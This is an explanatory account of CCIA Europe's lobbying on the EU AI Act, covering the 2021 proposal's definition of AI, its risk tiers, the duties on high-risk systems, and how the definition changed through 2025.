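# CCIA Europe's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

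## The April 2021 proposal, the consultation and CCIA Europe

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft on 21 April 2021 and took public comments until 6 August. CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association whose members include some of the world's largest technology companies, submitted a response. It argued that the Commission had defined AI too broadly and had set excessive requirements for "high-risk" systems, the category regulated most strictly short of a ban.

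The European Commission proposed the regulation mainly to ensure that AI on the EU market was safe and respected fundamental rights, and to stop member states from passing 27 different laws. It promised rules "limited to the minimum necessary requirements" in the memorandum that opens its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Much of the argument with industry was about whether the proposal kept that promise.

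### What counted as AI

Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an "AI system" as software that was developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces this definition beside comments from Hungary, Ireland and France.

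The European Commission put three groups of methods on the techniques list:

- machine learning of every kind, including deep learning, in which software learns patterns from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

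The test about outputs excluded very little, since most software produces some result for a purpose that somebody chose. Whether software counted as an AI system therefore depended almost entirely on the list, and the list's last group was very wide. On a plain reading, a simple statistical formula that a lender fitted to its old loans to predict who would default was an AI system, because it used a "statistical approach" and produced predictions for an objective the lender set.

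The European Commission wanted a definition of AI clear enough for legal certainty and flexible enough to last. Its proposal would therefore have let it update the list of techniques through delegated acts, which are measures that a law empowers the Commission to adopt itself. Any new technique would have had to be similar to those already listed.

The legal scholars Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that the definition covered "almost every computer program". They thought a wide definition made sense for the outright bans, because a person whom the state scores or manipulates is no better off if the software runs on hand-written rules. They objected to applying it to the high-risk duties, which the Commission had justified by the special features of machine learning, such as opacity, dependence on data and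 autonomous behaviour. Simple rule-based programs have few or none of these features. This narrower complaint seems more useful, since the broad definition was a serious burden only where heavy duties followed from it.

### The tiers of risk

The proposal would have imposed no new obligations on most software that met the definition. The Commission based obligations on how AI was used, and sorted those uses into four tiers.

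The Commission proposed banning four practices: subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, exploiting people's age or disability in ways likely to cause such harm, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition) by police in public places. Police could still use live identification to find victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to trace suspects in serious crimes.

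The Commission proposed only transparency requirements for some other systems. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, when software was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, or when a realistic image or recording was artificial. All other systems would face no new obligations, though companies could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, the vast majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, fell into this unregulated group.

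High-risk systems were the next category after banned practices, and a system could qualify in two ways. Under the first, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product safety law in Annex II that already required an outside body to check the product before sale. Those laws covered machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among other goods. Annex II listed cars, aircraft and trains separately. The AI Act would not apply to them directly, but the Commission would have to take the proposal's requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

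The other route was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas.

| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking students |
| Employment | Screening job applications, allocating tasks, monitoring workers |
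| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, dispatching emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predicting reoffending, assessing evidence |
| Migration and borders | Assessing travellers' risk, examining asylum claims |
| Justice | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

Under Article 6, any listed use was automatically high-risk, regardless of how much harm a particular system could do or how much it influenced the final decision. A tool that only filtered out incomplete job applications would have been in the same tier as one that ranked the candidates, provided both counted as AI. The proposal exempted credit scoring by "small scale providers for their own use" but had no similar exemption for the other listed uses.

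The Commission could add uses to Annex III within its eight areas if they were at least as risky as those already listed. It had to weigh factors including the severity of the harm, how dependent people were on the outcome and how easily the outcome could be reversed. Ebers and colleagues wanted a finer classification of risk, which companies might have welcomed. They also thought the list was too short and should include insurance premiums and housing, while other critics wanted it cut back.

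### What high-risk providers had to do

Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, had fewer; the Commission called it the "user". A provider's location made no difference if it sold into the EU, and the rules also reached foreign companies whose systems produced output for use there. For a high-risk system, the European Commission wanted the provider to:

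- run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use;
- train and test the system on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and examine that data for bias;
- write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date, including the main design choices, the origin of the data and the test results;
- build in logging, so that a record exists of how the system has operated;
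- give users clear instructions, including the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm;
- design the system so that a human can oversee it, override its output and stop it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Providers also needed a quality-management system, according to *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) on the law blog Inside Global Tech. They had to report serious incidents once the product was in use.

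Some of this wording was absolute. Data sets had to be free of errors, which seems very hard to prove for a set with millions of records. The people overseeing a system had to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, a difficult standard to meet with deep learning.

Before launch, the provider had to show through a conformity assessment that the system met all these requirements. The Commission proposed two main forms of assessment. Under internal control, the provider examined its own quality-management system, documentation and design process. Under the stricter procedure, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, called a "notified body", carried out the assessment. It had full access to the training and testing data and could demand the source code if necessary. It could also refuse a certificate, and if it did so because of the training data, the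 provider had to retrain the system before applying again.

The Commission proposed that providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance through internal control, with an exception for remote biometric identification. It reasoned that the sector was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. AI in regulated products would go through the outside checks that already existed for those products. Any substantial modification would require a new assessment, unless the provider had planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. This requirement mattered to companies that update their software constantly.

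JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*, a law-firm briefing, gives a maximum fine of €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, such as social scoring, and for breaches of the data-quality rules, which required error-free data. For other breaches, the maximum was €20 million or 4%. In the top band the higher of the two figures applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to* (2021), so companies with a turnover above €500 million faced a maximum of 6% of turnover.

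### The consultation

"Have your say" is the Commission's website where companies, associations, public bodies and individuals can comment on its initiatives. CEPIS's *Have your say* (2021), a notice from a federation of European computing societies, gave 30 June 2021 as the closing date for feedback on the AI Act. The Commission kept the consultation open until 6 August and received 304 pieces of feedback, by the count of a law firm writing on JD Supra.

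The Commission had held a larger consultation in 2020, when respondents could still influence what it would propose. It published a White Paper setting out policy options that February, and by June it had received 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. The feedback in the summer of 2021 came after the proposal had been published. CEMA's *Machinery Regulation* (2021), a note by the European farm-machinery association about a law proposed on the same day, describes such feedback as extra material for the Commission to bring to its discussions with the Parliament and the Council. Nobody had to act on it, so an association that wanted the text changed needed to persuade the institutions that could amend it.

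Those were the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the European Parliament, which have equal standing under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Council adopted its negotiating position (its "general approach") on 6 December 2022 and Parliament its own on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated a common text with the Commission in talks known as the trilogue. The result became law as Regulation 2024/1689, which EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206 EU* (2021) dates to 13 June 2024.

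### CCIA Europe before the proposal

CCIA, founded in 1972, describes itself as an international, not-for-profit trade association for technology and communications companies. In January 2021 its home page listed 27 members, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel, Samsung, Twitter and Uber, and smaller firms such as Mozilla and the Finnish delivery company Wolt. Apple and Microsoft were not listed. The list covered the whole association, with no separate list for Brussels. During the final negotiations on the Act, Tech Monitor named Apple among the companies that CCIA Europe represented, but that later report does not show which companies it represented when it filed its feedback in 2021.

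Under the proposal, some CCIA Europe members would be providers of high-risk systems, some would be deployers, and many would be both. Uber and Wolt had a stake in the Annex III entry on task allocation because their apps assign jobs to drivers and couriers.

CCIA had been lobbying on the subject for more than a year by then. In January 2020 its vice president in Brussels, Christian Borggreen, wrote to the Commission asking for targeted rules. CCIA wanted them to focus on the most sensitive applications and sectors, such as public health. The Commission's White Paper followed in February and raised the possibility of a conformity assessment before launch, with testing, inspection or certification.

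In its 12 June response, CCIA (2020) warned against "lengthy, bureaucratic approval processes", which it said could push European startups to launch elsewhere. It proposed instead that companies test high-risk applications themselves against EU requirements, and that authorities step in afterwards, when required and in limited circumstances. It also asked for a "more nuanced and proportionate" definition of high-risk. In further comments on 10 September, CCIA (2020) asked for a clear, narrow definition based on specific uses rather than whole categories of technology. It accepted a mix of checks before and after launch, and repeated its warning about slow approvals.

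CCIA's last intervention before the Commission published its proposal was another letter from Borggreen, announced three weeks earlier, on 31 March 2021. According to CCIA's (2021) summary, Borggreen cautioned against imposing any conformity assessment requirements, on the ground that they would delay new products in the EU and encourage European innovators to launch elsewhere. This position looks somewhat harder than before, but the announcement is short, so the change may be one of emphasis.

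CCIA offered no figures for this effect in its announcements, and the argument is weaker for relocation than for delay. A European startup that moved abroad would still face the same assessment whenever it sold into the EU. It could avoid the assessment only by staying out of the European market, or postpone it by entering later, and either would mainly hurt European customers. The length of the delay would depend on the kind of assessment. Providers could plausibly wait months for a notified body, but the Commission proposed self-assessment for most of Annex III.

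On that point the proposal was fairly close to what CCIA had asked for in June 2020. Annex III was also a list of uses, as CCIA had wanted in September, although eight areas with automatic entry is not obviously narrow. These early requests all concerned the high-risk category and its checks. CCIA did not object to the definition of AI in any of the four announcements, and there was no list of techniques to object to until April 2021.

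## What CCIA Europe asked for in 2021

Besides its 2021 filing, CCIA Europe explained its position on the proposal in three other documents: a statement on 21 April 2021, the day of the proposal; a joint letter with nine other associations on 4 October 2021; and a position paper that CCIA released on 4 January 2022. The detailed requests and reasons in this section come from those three documents. The filing may have worded them differently or made other requests.

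### Support for a risk-based law

CCIA supported the proposal's central idea of basing obligations on risk. In CCIA's statement of 21 April, Christian Borggreen, who ran the Brussels office, said he was "encouraged by the EU's risk-based approach". He hoped the institutions would clarify and target the text "to avoid unnecessary red tape for developers and users". He added that regulation alone would not make the EU a leader in AI.

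CCIA and its nine co-signatories repeated this support in their *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). They also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision, as long as the rules were clear and the same in every member state. They wanted the Act to build on existing data protection and product safety law so companies would not face conflicting duties.

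The disagreement was therefore about where the law's boundaries lay and what followed from crossing them.

### The definition of AI

In the joint letter, the ten associations called the definition "extremely broad" and objected that it covered tools most software companies commonly use. Their one example was "statistical methods", from the last group in the techniques list. They asked the Commission to clarify the distinctions between AI, deep learning, algorithms, automated processes and "traditional software". They argued that this would also help small firms, especially those that had only recently digitalised their operations.

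CCIA Europe offered no replacement definition, and it would be hard to build one from those terms. Deep learning is a kind of AI, every program runs on algorithms, and traditional software can automate decisions as neural networks can. Still, the aim is fairly clear. CCIA (2022) was more direct the following April, asking legislators to narrow the definition to avoid "unintentionally regulating traditional technologies".

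Other industry groups were more specific. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), filed on 6 August, that people do not generally consider statistical, search and optimisation methods to be AI. It wanted the definition to mention autonomy. DOT Europe (2021), an association of online companies, asked in September for the definition to exclude purely statistical systems and linear programming, a standard optimisation method that a haulier might use to plan the cheapest deliveries. Tech Monitor reported that the trade body techUK, Huawei and IBM also wanted a narrower definition. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another technology association, welcomed the proposal in its initial findings of 10 August and left its concrete recommendations for a later paper.

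Industry groups agreed more about the problem with the definition than about how to fix it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), the employers' federation BusinessEurope recommended the definition by the High-Level Expert Group, a panel that had advised the Commission. It wanted to focus on systems that show intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy. But the panel's 2019 text, reproduced in *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021) by the European consumer organisation BEUC, includes search and optimisation among AI techniques, so adopting it might not have given the U.S. Chamber what it wanted.

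The broad definition by itself would have placed very little burden on a company, because the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems, as the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A retailer that forecast its sales with a statistical formula would have been using an AI system but would have had no new duties as a result. It would have had to check that none of its software fell into a listed high-risk area, which would have been a real burden for a company with hundreds of products but a modest one for most.

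The ten associations replied that the definition, combined with the "broad issue areas" in the high-risk category, extended the law well beyond risks specific to AI. BSA, an association of software companies, gave an example in August 2021. Annex III listed "task allocation" at work, and BSA said this could include software that routes phone calls, which it considered no risk to health or fundamental rights. On a plain reading, a call centre program that sends each caller to the next free agent by a hand-written rule used a logic-based approach and allocated tasks to workers, so it could have faced the full set of high-risk duties.

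A narrower definition would have exempted that program, but not one that learned from past calls which agent suits which caller, although the second seems hardly more dangerous. To exempt both, legislators would have had to change Annex III. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) warned that the definition would impose significant costs on "a broad array of software". They were right about how much software it covered, but most of the cost depended on the list of uses in Annex III.

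Narrowing the definition would also have exempted some simple tools with serious effects. If legislators had dropped statistical methods from the list of techniques, a lender that used a statistical formula to refuse loans might have avoided the high-risk duties, while one that used a neural network would have had to meet them all.

AI Austria, a national AI association, raised this problem in its submission under the heading "same effect same regulation". It objected that a company could avoid the law by building a banned or high-risk application with techniques that were not on the list. It wanted the bans and duties to cover any measure with an equivalent effect. The objection was fairly weak against the Commission's list, which left out few techniques, but it is much stronger against the shorter list that CCIA's allies had in mind.

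AI Austria also signed the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national associations. The associations called the definition "too broad" and, in the same passage, asked for equal treatment of equivalent techniques. These requests are in tension. Legislators could satisfy both by defining AI narrowly and basing the duties on how a system is used, regardless of technique, but then the definition would hardly matter and the Act would be a general law on automated decisions. Lawyers and academics who spoke to Tech Monitor in April 2021 preferred a middle course, a definition based on a system's properties or effects, which they expected to remain suitable for longer than a list of methods.

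BEUC wanted to keep the definition broad to cover future applications, but agreed that it should exclude spreadsheets with statistical formulas. It proposed giving such examples in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, and leaving the list of techniques unchanged. This would have easily dealt with the most absurd cases. It would have helped less with software between a spreadsheet and a neural network, because a recital guides the reading of the articles without overriding them.

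BEUC also noticed a consequence of the broad definition that the ten associations did not discuss. The proposal stopped member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allowed it, so governments would have lost the power to regulate a great deal of software on which the Act imposed no duties. BEUC saw this as a threat to consumers, but it was an advantage for companies. If legislators had removed statistical software from the definition, as CCIA's side wanted, national parliaments would have been freer to write their own rules for it.

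### Which systems should count as high-risk

In March 2021, CCIA asked for a "narrowly defined set" of high-risk applications. The October signatories wanted to base the high-risk category on "measurable harm and potential impact", and they objected to two parts of the Commission's version.

CCIA Europe found the definition of "safety component" open to interpretation and asked for a clear link to existing EU product laws. It also wanted the Act to focus on outcomes that threaten safety, health or fundamental rights, without treating every safety component as high-risk. The proposal already had such a link for machinery and medical devices, because a component counted as high-risk only if the product needed an outside check under those laws. The complaint is stronger for critical infrastructure, where Annex III used the term without that condition.

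The other was task allocation. In the joint letter, the signatories defended algorithms on digital marketplaces as a source of "vital earnings opportunities" and asked the Commission to weigh the benefits of restricting them against reduced access to flexible work. The signatories included Delivery Platforms Europe and Move EU, an on-demand transport association, and CCIA's members included Uber and Wolt.

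This argument is weaker than BSA's. High-risk status did not prohibit platforms from assigning jobs by algorithm. Workers would have lost opportunities only if compliance costs had led platforms to offer less work, and the associations did not estimate that effect. If an algorithm decides who gets vital earnings, that is also a reason to check it carefully.

CCIA made its most general request in January 2022, when its policy adviser Inma Perez Ruiz announced the position paper and recommended "a proper risk assessment" to determine when a particular use posed a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If this assessment had replaced automatic high-risk classification under Annex III, it could have distinguished a tool that ranks job candidates from one that only filters out incomplete applications.

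A provider that assesses its own system has an obvious interest in finding the risk low. If an authority does the assessment instead, companies have to wait for a decision, the kind of delay CCIA had been warning about since 2020. Either way, a company would know less in advance than it would from a fixed list, and legal certainty was one of the things CCIA most wanted. By April 2022 CCIA was asking for "a clear methodology" for the category, which would have reduced this uncertainty, but its announcement did not describe one.

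Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that Parliament or the Council could veto any use the Commission wanted to add to the fixed list.

Other associations asked for much the same. DOT Europe wanted to limit the category to "dangerous and harmful applications", and BusinessEurope wanted to refine the classification rules. According to Tech Monitor, TechUK proposed including only systems with a high probability of harming a user. That test seems too narrow, since a control system for a gas network might kill people even if it very rarely failed.

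BEUC asked for more uses to be added to the list, such as AI that sets insurance premiums. It also wanted basic principles like fairness and transparency to apply to every AI system, including virtual assistants and the software that organises social media feeds. That would have made CCIA's complaint about the breadth of the definition much stronger, because even the retailer with its sales forecast would have had duties.

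### Requirements that companies could meet

The ten associations considered two requirements unworkable or disproportionate as the Commission had worded them. They said that requiring training data to be complete and free of errors set "an impossible standard", and suggested a duty to make "best efforts" or follow "industry standards" instead.

CCIA Europe was probably right about the original wording. The European AI Forum called the same article "unrealistic" and pointed out that even representative data can mislead, while DOT Europe asked for changes to "impractical requirements for training data". But CCIA Europe's suggested replacements are looser than they needed to be, because a company could make its best efforts with poor data and still sell a system that treated people unfairly.

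Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Tech Monitor that large companies were likely to shape the industry standards because small firms rarely have time to sit on technical committees. BEUC accepted standards for technical matters but did not want them used to settle legal questions, such as which kinds of bias the law prohibits.

The signatories also objected to showing source code to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. They wanted the Trade Secrets Directive, the EU's law on confidential business information, to protect the code. Companies have good reason to fear leaks, but showing code to an authority in confidence is different from publishing it. An authority that could never see the code would depend heavily on the provider's documents and on outside tests.

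The ten associations did not estimate the cost of compliance. Tech Monitor reported an EU estimate of about €7,000 for a conformity assessment. Linck doubted that estimate because it covered only the audit, not the staff who prepare for it or any consultants a small firm might need.

BEUC wanted stricter checks on high-risk systems. It asked for outside assessment as the rule, with self-assessment only for systems that were not high-risk. It also wanted providers to send their results to the authorities before launch. The Commission's proposal fell between BEUC's position and the one CCIA had taken in March, when it cautioned against any conformity assessment.

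### Dividing duties between provider and deployer

CCIA's announcement of the joint letter emphasizes a better distribution of responsibilities between the developers and users of high-risk systems. The signatories especially had in mind companies that offer general-purpose tools, either as open-source models or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Their example was an open API for detecting deepfakes, which a police force might use in investigations. The provider might not know about that use and might be unable to meet the high-risk requirements for it.

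CCIA Europe made a similar point about monitoring after launch, a duty the Commission had placed almost entirely on providers, on the model of product safety law. It argued that the supplier of an AI service often cannot see how customers have built the service into their own systems, and may need their help to fix a problem.

The proposal might not have applied to the provider in the deepfake example. As BEUC explains, the Commission classified systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intended. A provider that offered a general tool with no high-risk use in mind could argue that the requirements did not apply to it. BEUC worried that companies could sell general-purpose systems for customers to develop further, and that the rules might not cover the resulting systems. The associations instead thought the rules would burden providers unfairly. BEUC's reading seems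 closer to the text, but the uncertainty was still a reason to clarify it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that users who turn a general tool into a high-risk system should have to comply. DOT Europe also asked for clearer responsibilities along the supply chain.

Like CCIA, the digital rights group Access Now (2021) argued in its August submission that no provider can foresee every risk of a system without knowing where and how people will use it. It concluded that deployers should do more, but it also welcomed the providers' duties and suggested strengthening them.

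Under the proposal, deployers had to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data, keep logs, and report any serious incident and stop using the system when one occurred. They had to assess the system's impact only where data protection law already required it. Access Now wanted an impact assessment for every high-risk system. It cited an opinion by the EU's data protection authorities that implied an assessment for any high-risk system processing personal data. Its new human rights assessment would therefore have applied only to high-risk systems that did not process personal data, which limited the extra work. Access Now also wanted a public database showing where organisations were using high-risk systems. It wanted public authorities to publish their assessments in full, because people usually cannot choose another provider when a government office uses AI.

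## How the definition of AI changed after 2021

The Council and Parliament each rewrote the Commission's definition of AI and dropped its list of techniques. They agreed on a third definition in the 2024 Act, and the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret that definition in 2025. This section uses two ordinary programs to illustrate the changes, a staff scheduler that uses linear programming and a credit score that uses logistic regression.

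A manager gives the scheduling program each employee's wage and maximum hours, and the number of hours each shift needs. The program then finds the rota with the lowest total wage bill within those limits. If employee i earns wᵢ an hour and works xᵢⱼ hours on shift j, it chooses the values of x that minimise Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ. The program produces the rota itself, although people write all its rules and it learns nothing from data.

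The credit score is an estimate of the probability p that an applicant will default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight. The lender calculates the weights from its records of past loans. The formula then stays the same until the lender recalculates the weights, and a clerk could use it to work out a score by hand.

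Annex III listed credit scoring and task allocation, which arguably includes assigning shifts. A program that scored credit or assigned shifts could therefore face the full high-risk duties, but only if it counted as AI.

| Version | Is the scheduler AI? | Is the credit score AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Unclear | Yes |
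| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Probably | Yes |
| AI Act, 2024 | Unclear | Yes |
| Commission's guidelines, 2025 | Probably not | Unclear |

Both were AI under the proposal because the Commission had listed optimisation methods and statistical approaches.

### The Council's version

Denmark was already pressing for a "clearer and narrower definition" in autumn 2021. In written comments that the Council circulated on 3 November, the Danish government objected that the proposal covered common statistical systems that had "been around for decades". It wanted a shorter list of techniques, a definition that required "a level of autonomy", and a recital excluding software that only applies codified rules.

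Denmark also doubted that the Commission should be able to update the list by itself. The EU treaties let the Commission amend only "non-essential" elements of a law through delegated acts, and Denmark asked for the Council's lawyers' advice on whether the definition of AI could count as non-essential.

CCIA Europe repeated its request on 22 April 2022, after Parliament's two lead negotiators published a draft report. It welcomed their amendments overall, but in CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Borggreen warned against "over-regulating entire categories of technologies".

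The Council changed the definition later that year, when the Czech government held the rotating presidency and drafted the compromises. Earlier drafts, by Slovenia and France, had defined AI by three functions (learning, modelling and reasoning) and kept the list of techniques. The Czech draft replaced the list with two families of methods (machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches).

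Slovenia objected in October, in a paper that the Council circulated as *Slovenia non-paper on AI system definition, AI HR classification criteria* (2022). It argued that the definition should describe what AI is, and that legislators who wanted to regulate less of it should limit the law's scope in Article 2. Naming only two families of techniques risked leaving out genetic algorithms, heuristic search and AI planning. Such systems can also behave unpredictably, which Slovenia considered the reason for regulating AI.

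Slovenia proposed a new list of techniques that included regression and optimisation. The proposal would have exempted a system only if people had hard-coded its model and programmed all its possible outputs in advance. The scheduler and the credit score would still have been covered, since nobody programs the rota in advance and the lender's weights come from data. This design seems tidier than the Czech one, but it would have done little for companies that wanted the law to exclude ordinary statistics.

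The Council kept the Czech approach. Its general approach defines an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. An earlier draft had required "a certain level" of autonomy, which the Council changed "for reasons of clarity and precision". The Council deleted Annex I and the Commission's power to amend it by delegated act. It still let the Commission specify and update techniques within the two categories through implementing acts, which give member states more control than delegated acts do.

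A new recital excluded systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Denmark had wanted a very similar exclusion for codified rules.

The Council narrowed the definition less than it appeared to. In another recital, its examples of machine learning included statistical techniques such as "logistic regression, Bayesian estimation", along with search and optimisation methods. This brought back almost all of the last group on the Commission's list, which industry had objected to most.

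That explicitly included the credit score. It is less clear whether the definition covered the scheduler, which uses an optimisation method. The Council described machine learning as learning from data, which the scheduler does not do. It described logic-based systems as reasoning over a store of expert knowledge, a description that barely fits a wage bill and some limits on hours. The recital on human rules does not resolve the question, because people write the scheduler's constraints but not the schedule it produces.

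### Who wanted the narrower definition

The Council said it had narrowed the definition to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". Euractiv, quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise attributed the change to member states' worries about including traditional software. CCIA had been making much the same complaint since October 2021.

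The Council's changes match Denmark's requests more closely. Denmark had asked for the definition to include autonomy and exclude codified rules, and the Council adopted both. The joint letter that CCIA signed gave statistical methods as its one example of excessive breadth, but the Council kept them as a form of machine learning. In its comments on the definition, Denmark cited the Commission's High-Level Expert Group and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, but no industry association. Slovenia also relied on the OECD, but to argue for keeping the definition broad.

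Lobbying could still have influenced the change. Denmark's comments came four weeks after the joint letter, and governments do not usually name the lobbyists who persuaded them. Showing that CCIA caused the change would require evidence such as a drafting suggestion that a government passed on, or a record of a meeting after which it changed its position. That the Council's text matches CCIA's request is much weaker evidence. Several other associations and at least one government had asked for the same thing, so the Council would probably have narrowed the definition without CCIA.

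### Parliament's version and the OECD

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. It defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The text later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024) contains no list of methods, and its definition does not include the word "infers". Parliament said it wanted to align the definition with the work of international organisations. According to GALA (2023), a legal blog, the model was the OECD's definition.

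CCIA had reacted to this wording a month earlier, when Parliament's lead committees voted on 11 May. In a statement that day, *AI Act*, it counted the alignment with the OECD among "some useful improvements", but it criticised most of the rest and accused members of abandoning the law's risk-based structure.

CCIA did not say why it liked the new definition, which was not obviously narrower. On its wording alone, Parliament's definition was broader than the Council's, since much software produces recommendations with some independence from human control. CCIA may have liked sharing a definition with other countries, because even a broad shared definition is useful to companies that sell the same product everywhere. It may also have relied on the recital in which Parliament distinguished AI from "simpler software systems or programming approaches" by AI's capacity for learning, reasoning or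 modelling.

In another recital, however, Parliament wrote that "comparably simpler techniques", including Bayesian estimation and decision trees, could also create legal gaps that the law needed to address, especially when combined with machine learning. It described machine learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, which is how the lender obtains its weights, so Parliament's definition covered the credit score. It probably covered the scheduler too, because the scheduler has an explicit objective and produces a rota without human control, though its owner could have argued that it was simpler software.

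### The wording of the 2024 Act

The final definition, in Article 3(1), combines elements of both drafts. It begins much like Parliament's, with a "machine-based system" designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it can keep learning in use but does not have to. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text or decisions. The Council had used "infers" in 2022, but the OECD has since updated its own definition too, so the final wording did not necessarily come from the Council's draft.

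The autonomy requirement excludes very little. In recital 12, legislators explained autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that work entirely under manual control. A program still counts as autonomous if a person types in all the data, as long as it produces the output by itself. The scheduler and the credit score both easily meet this requirement. Denmark and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted autonomy in the definition to keep traditional software out, but on this reading it hardly does so.

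The definition depends mainly on the word "infers", which legislators gave two senses in recital 12. One is the process of obtaining outputs when the system is in use, as when the credit formula turns an applicant's details into a probability. The other is the ability to derive a model or algorithm from inputs or data, which mainly concerns how people build the system, as when the lender calculates the weights.

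Recital 12 also contains the Council's two categories of methods and its exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people. The categories no longer limit the definition in Article 3(1), but they guide how authorities and courts read "infers".

On a plain reading, the credit score is AI because it learns from data how to predict default. Whether the scheduler is AI remains unclear. Recital 12 covers systems that infer from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", which fairly describes a linear programme. But it also excludes operations that follow rules set by people, and a company could describe its scheduler that way.

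### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The European Commission approved a first version of its guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and issued the final text on 29 July. Almost everyone in the 2021 debate would have welcomed some of the exclusions. The guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets, as BEUC had suggested, along with databases that filter customers, dashboards that chart sales, and forecasts that only predict an average.

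The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make software AI, yet it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which is a search method.

The scheduler has the same problem, but the case for excluding it is stronger. The Commission excludes from the definition systems that use machine learning to speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, so it would be strange to include the traditional methods themselves. Linear programming is also old, and the Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". That is a poor test in general, since a method's age has little to do with its effect on people, and neural networks are decades old too.

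The same passage mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" as falling outside the definition. Read alone, those words exclude the credit score, although the Council had named logistic regression as machine learning in 2022. But the passage concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and its examples are faster weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth. A credit score is a prediction about a person and does not speed up another calculation. A lender could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

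If it does apply, the Commission has created the gap that AI Austria warned about in 2021, and lenders could avoid the high-risk duties by choosing the simpler method.

Many companies had asked for this exclusion. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS, covers the consultation behind the guidelines. Respondents rated how badly each part of the definition needed clarification, and 142 gave "infers" the maximum of ten. Many wanted logistic regression and rule-based systems left out. Others feared that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to escape the law. In its response, *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices*, the financial-markets association AFME asked the Commission to explain the difference between "basic data processing" and "a model that infers".

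Industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents, and private citizens 5.74%. The Commission says it took the consultation into account, which is stronger evidence of outside influence than there is for the Council's 2022 change. However, this evidence concerns respondents in general rather than CCIA specifically.

Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU*, complained that the guidelines "leave plenty of grey" but doubted that this matters much in practice. They expected heavily regulated uses to need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI, and considered the question "largely academic" for other uses. This is probably right for most software, but credit scoring is an exception because it is heavily regulated and a simple formula can be enough to do it.

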